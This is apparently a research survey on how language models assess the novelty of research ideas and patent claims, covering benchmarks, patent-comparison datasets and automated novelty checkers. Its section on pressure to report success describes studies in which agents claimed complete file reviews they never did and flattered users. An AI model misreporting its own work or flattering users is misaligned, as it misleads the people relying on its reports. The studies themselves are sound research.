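| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. This suggests that a model may lose little accuracy by abstaining. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring caused the difference.

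The same arithmetic applies to novelty. Suppose a test contains 100 ideas, of which 80 are new. A model that calls every idea new scores 80 points without reading any papers. A model that checks 30 ideas, judges them all correctly and declines to answer on the rest scores 30.

A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because this kind of scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. This is normal when checking novelty, since a search for earlier versions of a new idea should find nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers according to a stated confidence threshold, which would at least make caution a sensible policy.

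None of the ten benchmarks tests whether an idea is new. More direct evidence comes from AI systems that review papers. Kousha and Thelwall describe a 2026 experiment in which Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims sound either more assertive or more cautious. Five language models then reviewed the papers. The assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and the cautious versions lower, although the effect varied between reviewers.

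A developer who trained a writing model with a reviewer that favors novelty claims would reward the model for making them. It is unclear whether any developer does this. In Kousha and Thelwall's data, ChatGPT gave higher originality scores to abstracts that contained novelty phrases, which fits this pattern. But the difference was only about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and some of those papers may have been more original.

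### Ideas that arrive without their sources

A model can also call an old idea new because it has learned the idea but not where it came from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) calls the result "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution caused by how a model generates text rather than by anyone's intent. A model generates text token by token and keeps no record of which documents a passage draws on. If a user later asks for references, the model has to generate those too and may invent them.

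In Mossel's account, the novelty claim often comes from the user. Models are typically careful not to call a derivation their own discovery. When asked, they report that they searched and couldn't find the result, and the user then declares it new. Mossel describes the misattribution as "laundered through the user". A report of a failed search can thus become a claim that the result is new, without anyone lying. Mossel gives no figures for how often this happens, and some systems make the claim themselves, as the AI Scientist does with its label.

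Researchers have shown that models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. There is less evidence that they reproduce ideas in the same way. Mossel predicts that they do, writing that "we expect the same at the level of ideas". Feng and colleagues suspect that Aletheia's answer to problem 1089 is "subconscious plagiarism", the kind of case Mossel has in mind, but they couldn't rule out that the model had worked the answer out.

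One reply is that people also build new ideas out of old ones. Mossel acknowledges a rival account in which models are an "engine of synthesis" that reasons from what it has absorbed to something new. Researchers who study science also define novelty as combining old ideas in new ways. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) measures how innovative a grant is by whether it combines earlier knowledge in familiar or unfamiliar ways, using the pairs of journals in its bibliography.

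A model can produce something new by combining old ideas. But that doesn't apply to the worst cases in Gupta and Pruthi's study, where a proposal matched one or two earlier papers part by part. Even a new combination should credit its sources, because readers need them to judge how much it adds. People forget their sources too, but a researcher who has just combined two papers can normally name them.

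Mossel argues that while companies keep their training data private, outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a proof or copied it, because that depends on what the model had read. He wants developers to publish searchable training data, along with the model and the full transcript, whenever they credit a discovery to an AI system. IBM has released the data for its Granite models, so some experiments are already possible. But losing the source of an idea doesn't by itself explain why a model calls the idea new, since the model could present it without commenting on its origin.

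### Pressure to report success

A claim that a search found nothing is partly a claim about the model's own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how far agents' reports of their own work can be trusted when the task is reviewing files. The paper defines an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that the log of its actions shows it didn't do.

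Researchers gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, which included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job was feasible, and the files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers asked each model to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to mislead. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them, leaving 1,140 runs.

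Even a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened, yet the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared what each agent delivered with a list, computed from the log, of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see how leaving material unread harmed the user.

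| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the same family, more capable models were no less likely to produce misleading reviews when they had left files unread. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegating parts of the job to subagents, which are additional copies of a model working under the first. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete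 ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the scenarios demanding because simpler file collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But there is little doubt that the behaviour exists, since the logs show which files an agent never opened.

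The cause is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders shown only a convincing final report may reward it over an honest account of unfinished work. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always completed the work it reported as done, and so never learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done. They tested neither explanation. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI has blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and says it reduced the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

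An agent can overclaim more easily about a literature search than about a folder of files. The folder holds a fixed set of files, so a log can show which ones the agent skipped, but nobody can list every paper a proper search should have covered. An agent that ran two queries, read three abstracts and reported "an extensive search found no prior work" would be overclaiming in much the same way as the agents in the experiment, but it would be harder to catch.

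Models can also flatter users who bring them their own ideas. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often four models gave excessive praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions from a standard exam-style test. For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates on moral reasoning were 53.9% and 67.7%. The praise was mostly for the user's answer or conclusion rather than the user. One example called an answer something "most people would not arrive at naturally", which is close to calling it original.

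Judging whether an idea is new is like answering the moral questions in that the model usually has no answer key to show that its praise is wrong. This may explain why the rates differ, but that is a guess, and the study didn't measure praise for novelty.

*NovBench* (2026) compared models' assessments of papers' novelty with human ones. The models exaggerated positive contributions, and general-purpose models gave more favourable feedback than models further trained on peer reviews. *NovBench* attributes this to a tendency to accommodate what users expect. But the assessments closely followed the papers' own descriptions of what was new, so the models may have been repeating the authors' claims more than trying to please users. The models trained on peer reviews sometimes made up weaknesses.

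### Which causes have been tested on novelty claims?

The best direct evidence concerns imitation and rewards. Researchers have counted novelty phrases in the kind of text that models learn from, and the models in *NovBench* judged novelty more harshly after training on harsher text. The experiment with rewritten submissions shows that AI reviewers reward assertive novelty claims, but not that any model learned to make such claims for that reason. The evidence for lost sources is less direct, because although there are confirmed cases of models presenting old ideas as new, nobody has traced one of those ideas from a training document to the output.

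The other explanations are inferred from other kinds of error. The pretraining bounds are about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and they are much weaker when the only possible answers are "new" and "not new". The scoring argument is based on general benchmarks, and the overclaiming study is based on file reviews. Overclaiming seems the most likely of these to apply to novelty claims, because a model that reports a literature search is also reporting on its own work.

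A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a model with public training data, such as Granite, and show it disguised versions of papers in that data and of papers outside it. They could then ask it whether each idea was new, sometimes offering "I haven't searched" as an answer and sometimes penalising mistakes. If the model called ideas from both groups new equally often, its novelty claims would not depend on whether the papers were in its training data.

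## How well do models compare a patent claim with an earlier document?

Finding the right document only helps if the model can then tell what the document discloses. Researchers can test this step separately from search by using patent records, which contain the claims, the earlier documents that examiners compared them with, and the examiners' conclusions. They give a model a claim and the relevant document, then compare its conclusion with the examiner's.

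Ikoma and Mitamura built the first dataset of this kind in February 2025 from 3,975 US computing cases in which the examiner had at first rejected a claim for lack of novelty. They used the rejected wording as examples of claims that lacked novelty, and the amended wording that the office later accepted as examples of novel claims. The model received a claim and the paragraphs that the examiner had cited against the original version, and had to decide whether those paragraphs disclosed every element of the claim.

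Half of the claims were new, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, scored highest, at 62%, when the prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to give an explanation before the verdict. Most of the smaller models scored close to 50%. Ikoma and Mitamura also tested the models with the claim alone. GPT-4o then scored 73%, compared with only 54% when the same style of prompt also included the cited paragraphs.

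### Why 73% is a warning

Nobody can tell from a claim alone whether a particular document discloses it. The three-feature text classifier, for example, is new compared with a paper on a search engine but not with one on a spam filter, even though its wording stays the same. GPT-4o must have relied on something else, and the length of the claim is an obvious candidate. Amendments usually add limitations, so the accepted claims in the training data averaged 216 words and the rejected ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura evened out the lengths for training, but the test set seems to have kept the difference.

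A model that relies on claim length is detecting whether a lawyer has already amended the claim. This doesn't help an inventor with a first draft, who could get a better result by adding unnecessary words.

When the models had the cited paragraphs, they tended to call claims new. Llama 3 70B recognised only 13% of the old claims when it had to explain its answers without worked examples, and 33% with them. Its verdicts were more reliable when it called a claim old, and 81% of these were correct with the examples. Ikoma and Mitamura read 20 of its explanations closely and found no invented content. All six wrong verdicts among them were old claims that the model had called new.

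Some of these mistakes concerned things the earlier document only implied. One claim described a memory system that creates and stores parity, extra data used to catch errors. The cited text never mentioned parity, but it described a data transfer that, according to Ikoma and Mitamura, implied it. In another case, the model got the verdict right but part of the reasoning wrong. The claim required a "latent modification instruction". The examiner had treated the earlier document's "speculative instruction prefix" as an example of one, but the model didn't recognize this.

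### Checking one feature at a time

A verdict of "new" is more useful if it identifies which feature the earlier document lacks. Knappich and colleagues therefore tested models on individual features as well as whole claims. Their dataset, FiNE-Patents, has 3,658 claims from European Patent Office applications, mostly in computing and telecommunications. Half of the claims are new. The others come from search opinions, in which an examiner cites, for each feature of a claim, the passages of the closest earlier document that disclose it. The new ones are again claims that the office granted after amendment.

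The models had three tasks:

- find the passages in the earlier document that disclose the claim's features;
- identify which features are new;
- decide whether the claim as a whole is new.

Knappich and colleagues compared two workflows. In the single-step workflow, the model gets the claim and the full document, which averages almost 12,000 words, and completes all three tasks in one response. In the feature-by-feature workflow, software or a model first splits the claim into features. The model then compares each feature with the document separately and, in a final call, turns the results into a verdict. The feature-by-feature workflow uses more than seven times as much input text but takes only 2.5 times as long, because the comparisons can run in parallel.

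The tests used Alibaba's open Qwen models because patent examination requires data security that is hard to guarantee with a model run by an outside company. Scores on the first two tasks are F1 scores out of 100. They combine the share of a model's selections that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it found.

| Task | Comparison method | Single step | Feature by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
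| Finding passages for the claim (F1) | 17.4 (embeddings) | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Identifying new features (F1) | 30.9 (word overlap) | 44.7 | 59.7 |
| Deciding whether the claim is new (accuracy) | 50.1% (guessing) | 69.1% | 63.3% |

The model results in the table are for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the study. It found more than half of the passages the examiner had cited, but the examiner had cited only about a fifth of the passages it selected. The second figure is a harsh measure, because an examiner who has found one passage that discloses a feature has little reason to cite all the others that do.

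Working feature by feature helped most with identifying what was new. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, improved from 38.6 to 53.7 on this task and beat the large model working in a single step. But neither model's verdicts on whole claims improved. The best accuracy, 70.7%, came from running the large model's single-step comparison several times and combining the answers.

Better passage retrieval probably wouldn't raise that figure much. When Knappich and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the passages the examiner had cited instead of those it had found itself, its accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 61.6%. The difficulty seems to lie in judging whether a passage discloses a feature, or in combining those judgements.

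### A classifier that doesn't need the evidence

The highest accuracy on whole claims was 75.2%, higher than any of these models reached. It came from BERT, a small language model from 2018, which Knappich and colleagues trained on the wording of the claims alone and which never received the earlier documents.

Knappich and colleagues had already tried to remove the obvious clues. They selected claims so that the old and new ones had the same distribution of lengths. They also deleted reference numerals, the bracketed numbers that link parts of a claim to a drawing, because granted claims contained 12.1 of them on average and initial claims only 0.3. To find the remaining clues, they trained a simpler classifier they could inspect. It relied on phrases that typically narrow a claim, such as "wherein" and "characterized", along with punctuation, the number of features and the technical field.

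They then built an adversarial test set to check whether the language models used the same clues. It contains 278 claims, half of them novel, all of which BERT had got wrong. The simpler classifier fell from 66.3% to 36.3%, well below chance, because the clues that usually helped it now led to wrong answers. The best language-model result fell only from 70.7% to 67.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a set.

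This is good evidence that the Qwen models weren't relying on the clues that BERT had learned. They also made some use of the earlier document. Qwen3-30B scored 61.4% with it and 53.7% without it, a modest gain of about eight percentage points. This comparison is more informative than the accuracy alone, and it takes little compute.

Researchers could remove this shortcut by pairing every claim with one earlier document that anticipates it and a similar one that doesn't. Existing datasets mostly do the reverse, holding the document fixed and changing the claim. With paired documents, a classifier that used only the claim would give the same answer both times and score exactly 50%. Clues in the documents might still give the answer away, so the documents would need a similar check.

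### How one missed feature changes the verdict

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model labels too many claims as new or too few. Half of the claims were new, but the share that a model labeled as new ranged from 3.2% to 88.5%, depending on the model and the workflow. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published results.

| Model and workflow | Claims called new | Accuracy | Old claims called new | New claims called old |
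|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning, single step | 3.2% | 52.0% | 2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, single step | 69.1% | 61.4% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, feature by feature | 88.5% | 57.9% | 80% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single step | 50.8% | 69.1% | 32% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 30.2% | 63.3% | 17% | 57% |

When asked to check claims feature by feature, Qwen3-30B wrongly labelled four out of five old claims as new. The version without extended reasoning almost never made this mistake, but only because it labelled nearly every claim as old.

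The logic of the single-document rule helps explain why a feature-by-feature check might lean towards "new". Claims in FiNE-Patents have about six features on average. Suppose an earlier document discloses all six features of a claim, and a model has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

Missing a single feature in the earlier document is enough to make a claim look new. A model that judges each feature correctly 95% of the time would therefore wrongly call a claim with six features new 26% of the time, and one with twelve features 46% of the time. To keep the error rate down to 5% with six features, the model would have to miss each feature less than 1% of the time.

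Real misses probably aren't independent, because a model that misreads the document may miss several features at once. The true figure could be from 5%, if the misses always happened together, to 30%, if they never did.

At the same error rate per feature, a model is much less likely to make the opposite mistake of calling a new claim old. Suppose one of the six features is new, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it in the document. To call the claim old, the model must make that mistake and also find all five of the other features, which happens about 4% of the time.

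This fits what happened with Qwen3-30B, but the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, erred the other way. Working feature by feature, it called only 17% of old claims new, but 57% of new claims old. Its verdicts don't fit its own findings very well. In the new claims, it marked as new about 82% of the text that applicants had added, and a single new feature should have been enough for a verdict of "new".

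The final step may be responsible, since another call to the model produces the verdict and nothing ensures that the verdict follows the rule. The model can also label a feature "partially disclosed", and it may have counted some of those features as disclosed in its verdict. Knappich and colleagues suspect that the summaries passed to the final step add noise or bias. When they left the summaries out for Qwen3-30B, the share of claims it classified as new fell from 88.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%.

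A short program could apply the rule strictly and remove such contradictions, but then overlooking a single feature could make the result wrong. Calibration against past cases could shift the balance between the two kinds of error, but it would have to be redone whenever the model or the workflow changed.

The comparison also depends on splitting the claim into features correctly. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) points out that if a model leaves out a feature, the earlier document appears to disclose more of the claim than it does, and if the model invents one, the document appears to disclose less. If a model dropped the third feature of the text classifier, for instance, the search-engine paper would seem to anticipate the claim. The proof checker Lean can confirm that the resulting analysis is well formed, but it can't detect the missing feature because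 it doesn't have the original claim. Using a model to split the claim doesn't always help. Knappich and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B identified new features better when claims were simply split at semicolons and line breaks.

### Adding obviousness

Examiners also have to decide whether a claim is obvious, and a model that confuses obviousness with a lack of novelty can reject a claim for the wrong reason. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested both judgements with 8,143 US examination records from 2015 to 2024. Given a claim and passages from the earlier documents, a model had to choose between a rejection for lack of novelty, a rejection for obviousness, and no rejection.

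Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.4, the highest of twelve models, against 32.3 for random answers. Most of the models scored below or only slightly above random. Several gave the same answer to nearly everything. GPT-4o tended to reject claims as obvious when it answered directly, but allowed most claims when it reasoned first. As with FiNE-Patents, the models were much better at finding the relevant text than at judging the claims. GPT-4o scored 63.3 at identifying which of five paragraphs the examiner had cited, against 27.1 for random choices.

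Lim and colleagues then trained three small models on examination records, and their scores on the three-way decision rose from 15–29 to 48–52. At least some of this gain may have come from clues in the claims' wording. Knappich and colleagues trained a simple classifier on PANORAMA's claims alone, and it scored 41, higher than most of the language models that were given the earlier documents.

### Results from 2026 models

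Newer models still have trouble linking features to evidence. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 30 cases. In each case, the model had to list the features of a target text, decide whether the supplied documents disclosed each one, and cite the evidence. Patent experts wrote the answer key. The researchers work for PatSnap, a company that sells patent search tools.

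Claude Opus 5 had the best F1 score for matching features to evidence, at 55.1. Listing the features was easier. In one set-up, Opus scored 18.5 points higher at listing than at matching, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher. Opus also had the best accuracy at deciding whether a feature was disclosed, at 74.4%. That is far below the 95% in the six-feature example, although the tests aren't directly comparable, and Hu and colleagues counted failed runs as wrong.

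The agent program running the model made a large difference here too. Qwen3.8-Max scored 54.9 at matching in Codex and zero in Hermes. Unusable output scores zero, so the gap probably reflects unusable output more than poor judgement. Thirty cases are too few to rank the leading models, which scored within a point or two of each other.

In another test, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel or Not?*, asked agents to examine 1,000 US applications and find the earlier documents themselves. Claude Opus 5 reached the same decision as the examiner in 87% of cases, but its reports used only 32.4% of the documents the examiner had cited. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, had the highest accuracy, 87.6%, but used just 19.5% of those documents.

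An agent can correctly reject a claim using a different document, so a low overlap doesn't prove that its reasoning was bad. But American examiners reject most applications on first review. If the test cases follow this pattern, a model could agree with most decisions by rejecting everything. The decision also covers the whole application and can rest on grounds other than novelty. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that the agents can compare a claim with an earlier document.

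*PatRe* (2026), an earlier test by some of the same researchers, compared GPT-5-mini's decisions with and without the earlier documents considered during the examination. The model matched the examiner's decision 50.0% of the time with the documents and 51.4% without them. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the strongest current models.

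### Are examiners' opinions a sound standard?

All of these scores except those in *PatentAgentBench* measure agreement with a patent office. European examinations are a comparatively good source because at least three examiners share responsibility for each application. The examiners still make mistakes, and the office sometimes revokes or narrows a patent after a competitor files an opposition.

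The labels for old claims may also be wrong, because they come from the examiner's first opinion. An applicant who disagrees with that opinion may still narrow the claim because it is cheaper than arguing, which leaves the original rejection in the record untested. If the examiner was mistaken, a model that correctly calls the original claim new is marked wrong.

The answer key for new features is also approximate. Knappich and colleagues treat all text the applicant added as new, but applicants also amend claims to deal with obviousness or unclear wording, so some of the added text may describe features the earlier document already discloses. They also included only applications that the office eventually granted, so the dataset leaves out claims that no amendment could have saved.

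It isn't clear how well people would do on these tests. In Ikoma and Mitamura's study, one of the two researchers tried 20 of the cases and got 12 right with the cited paragraphs and 13 right without them, but that is one person and a tiny sample. Lim and colleagues had seven patent professionals check whether software had correctly extracted examiners' decisions and reasons from the records. The professionals disagreed on about a third of the claims, often because the records were ambiguous. They weren't judging novelty, but professionals who disagree about what an examiner decided may well also disagree about whether the decision was right.

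Errors in the labels can't explain why one set-up calls 3% of claims new and another 88%, but they could easily account for a gap of a few points between two models. Without a score for experienced examiners working independently on the same cases, it is hard to say how far 70.7% is from the best achievable score.

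## How do systems check research novelty against retrieved papers, and how well do they do it?

A system that checks the novelty of a research idea usually has to find the earlier papers itself, and the idea doesn't come with a list of features as a patent claim does. Most systems therefore extract the contributions from a paper or proposal, write search queries, retrieve papers, discard most of them, compare the rest with the contributions and report the result.

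### From 2,328 search results to 73 papers

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the novelty of papers under peer review against retrieved papers. Its worked example is "AgentGym-RL", a paper about training language-model agents by trial and error on multi-step tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the paper and writes a short phrase describing its main task. It then extracts up to three contributions that the authors claim, leaving out any that are only performance figures. For example, one contribution of "AgentGym-RL" is a software framework for training agents in many different environments. For the task and each contribution, the model writes a query and two paraphrases, because earlier papers may use other words for the same thing. It leaves any names the paper has coined out of the queries, since earlier papers wouldn't contain them.

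That makes 12 queries for "AgentGym-RL", which go to WisPaper, an academic search engine.

| Stage | Main task (3 queries) | Contributions (9 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 774 | 1,554 |
| Fully relevant, according to the search engine | 210 | 336 |
| After removing duplicates | 163 | not reported |
| Highest-ranked papers kept | 50 | 30 |

Seven of the 80 remaining papers were on both lists, so removing the duplicates leaves 73. The system also removes the submission itself and any paper published after it, though neither filter removed anything here.

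The relevance filter discarded 1,782 of the 2,328 results before any model had compared a paper with a contribution. If the filter discards a crucial paper, the later steps can't recover it.

The system uses the 50 papers on the main task to map the field. It compares the papers found for the contributions more closely. The model reads the full text of the submission and of one earlier paper at a time, and for each contribution it answers "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear". For example, "AgentGym-RL" claims a new framework, and the model answered "cannot refute" for "Long-Horizon Interactive Agents" because that paper trains agents in a single environment, while "AgentGym-RL" covers web navigation, games and other tasks.

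A "can refute" answer needs matching quotations from both papers. Models sometimes invent quotations, so an ordinary program looks for each one in the source. It splits the quotation into pieces called anchors and counts an anchor as found if at least 60% of its words match. It then calculates

$$\text{confidence} = 0.7c + 0.3h,$$

where $c$ is the average share of words matched in the anchors it found, and $h$ is the share of anchors it found. If the matches are scattered, with gaps of more than 300 tokens, the program halves the score. A quotation passes if it scores above 0.6.

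If the program finds every anchor and 90% of the words match, the score is $0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93$ and the quotation passes. If the same matches are scattered through the paper, the score falls to 0.465 and the quotation fails. Scattered matches can't score more than 0.5, so the model can't pass the check by combining text from distant parts of a paper.

However, the test is lenient about wording. A quotation with two-thirds of its anchors found and 65% of their words matching would score about 0.66 and pass, and a quotation that dropped the word "not" could pass easily. The program establishes only that a passage roughly like the quotation exists, and the model still judges whether that passage refutes the contribution.

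If the quotations fail, the system changes "can refute" to "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they think a false accusation harms authors more than a missed overlap does. "Unclear" would be more accurate, since a reader may take "cannot refute" to mean that the model compared the papers and found a real difference. Zhang and colleagues do warn that the phrase covers only the papers the system retrieved.

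They have published reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions but have not measured the reports' accuracy, and they list a comparison with expert judgement as future work. The system also can't interpret figures or reliably read equations, so it is least useful for papers whose main contribution is mathematical or visual.

### Two variations on the pipeline

Shahid and colleagues based their Idea Novelty Checker on the definition of novelty they wrote for their own raters. It differs from OpenNovelty mainly in how it filters papers. It searches Semantic Scholar both by keyword and for passages that resemble the whole idea, then keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. GPT-4o ranks these by how well they match the idea's field of application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation method. GPT-4o then judges the idea's novelty using the top ten papers and 15 example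 ideas labelled by experts.

The verdicts from Shahid and colleagues' check matched the experts' labels on 81% of 32 test ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. They also tested the prompts from two other checks on the same ideas, with the same ten papers per idea. The prompt from Si and colleagues' idea generator, run with GPT-4o, agreed with the experts on 78% of the ideas. The AI Scientist's prompt agreed on 47%, partly because it produced no decision on 18 ideas, and these were counted as "not novel".

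The difference between 81% and 78% is one idea out of 32. The same two people labelled both the examples and the test ideas, and one system generated most of both sets. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the Idea Novelty Checker an advantage.

The ranking step appears to make a much larger difference. In a separate test on 58 ideas that were not new, the full system correctly identified 90% as not new. That fell to 14% when GPT-4o ranked papers by general relevance instead, and to 5% with keyword search alone. The drop to 14% is surprising because the full system's ranking and the general-relevance ranking shared about eight of their top ten papers. If the ranking explains the drop, the decisive paper must usually have been one of the other two. The test included no new ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the full system would wrongly label a new idea as not new.

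*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) keeps most of OpenNovelty's steps but searches a fixed local collection, which had 1,167 papers when Tian and Liang inspected it. It also adds a kind of trial, in which one model instance, the Prosecutor, argues that the paper overlaps with earlier work, and a Defender argues that it is distinctive. A Judge then scores the paper from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), and a Critic can send the score back once for revision.

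The system was tested on 50 papers, ten for each novelty score. The scores came from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores derived from expert reviews.

| Scoring method | Average distance from the expert score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings, no language model | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single model | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four roles | 1.26 |
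| Qwen3, single model | 1.22 |
| Qwen3, four roles | 1.16 |

A program that gave every paper a 3 would have an average error of 1.2 points, because it would be off by two on the 1s and 5s, off by one on the 2s and 4s, and correct on the 3s. Only one of the five methods does better, and its total error over 50 papers is just two points lower.

Differences in the prompts also confound the comparison between one model and four roles. The single model was told to prefer a 3 when the evidence was mixed, while the Judge was warned against using 3 as a default. The search also had no date filter, so a paper published after the submission could count against it. Tian and Liang disclose all of this and describe the system as a prototype. This evidence gives little reason to think that the trial format helps.

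### An audit with the answer planted

A good novelty check must reject old ideas and keep new ones, but small sets of expert labels are a weak test of both. Liu and colleagues, in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, made larger sets by controlling which earlier papers a check could find. They tested seven existing checks, a simplified version of OpenNovelty, and their own check, ClaimNov. Each check received a short proposal and searched a fixed pool of earlier papers instead of the internet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the judgements for every check that uses a language model, except for some of ClaimNov's preliminary steps.

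For the old ideas, they took 100 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected as highlights in 2026. All had first appeared after March 2026, too late for the model to have learned them in training. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as a proposal in four ways:

- changing only "we did" to "we propose";
- paraphrasing it thoroughly;
- giving it a different motivation and a new order;
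- restructuring it so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work.

Five papers had no usable pool, which left 380 disguised proposals. Each pool contained the original paper and up to 19 similar, older papers, so the correct answer was to reject each proposal.

They then removed the original paper from the pool and ran the same proposals again. None of the remaining papers contained the idea, so the correct answer was now to keep the proposal. A check that still rejected it wasn't relying on the original paper, even if it had named that paper the first time.

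Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the new ideas, 100 based on each of 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea's contributions with papers from before and after the March cutoff. Liu and colleagues used 400 ideas for which Opus found at least one contribution in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. "Later published" is a slight exaggeration, because researchers may have published only one part of an idea.

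Finally, they made 100 hybrids, each by adding a contribution from an older paper to one of these new ideas. A check should keep a hybrid and, ideally, identify the old part.

| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Hybrids kept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
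| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 83 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

Si and colleagues' check has a perfect score in the first column, but the other columns show that the score is worthless because the check rejects nearly everything. It named the right source for 379 of the disguises, but it would have rejected almost all of them without that source.

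The decision rules explain much of the pattern. Si and colleagues' check compares the proposal with five papers one at a time and rejects it if any of them seems to share its problem and approach, so the check has five chances to make a mistake. The check in CoI-Agent, another system that generates research ideas, rejects only proposals close to plagiarism, and it did much better. ARC, part of an automated research pipeline, compares keywords without a language model. It caught most of the lightest disguises and none of the other three kinds.

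Two of the worst results, those for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval, may be unfair to the systems. Both give scores, so Liu and colleagues had to choose the cut-off for rejection. With the best possible cut-off, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises instead of none, but it would also have rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

### How ClaimNov scores an idea

ClaimNov uses a small model, GPT-4o mini, to split a proposal into one to four claims. Each claim is about a problem, a method, a resource such as a dataset, or a result. The system has already split the pool of papers in the same way, and it retrieves the most similar claims of the same type. GPT-4o mini then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).

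To combine the ratings, ClaimNov first converts a rating $\ell$ to a number $e$ between 0 and 1:

$$e = \frac{\ell - 1}{4}.$$

It then sorts the matches from strongest to weakest and takes a weighted average in which each weight is half the one before. Suppose a claim has three matches, rated 5, 3 and 2. These become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{1.3125}{1.75} = 0.75.$$

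The claim's novelty is what remains, $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

Real runs normally use at least ten matches per claim. If one earlier paper covers a claim completely and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5. Under the single-document rule of patent law, that one paper would be enough to show that the claim isn't novel, whereas ClaimNov's formula gives a lower novelty score if several papers cover the claim than if only one does.

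The proposal's overall score is another weighted average, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources. Liu and colleagues chose these weights to suit AI research, and other fields might need different ones.

Sonnet 4.6 makes the verdict rather than the score. It reads the proposal's claims, the matching earlier claims with their ratings, and the abstracts of the papers those earlier claims came from, then decides whether any one paper has substantially the same core problem and core approach as the proposal.

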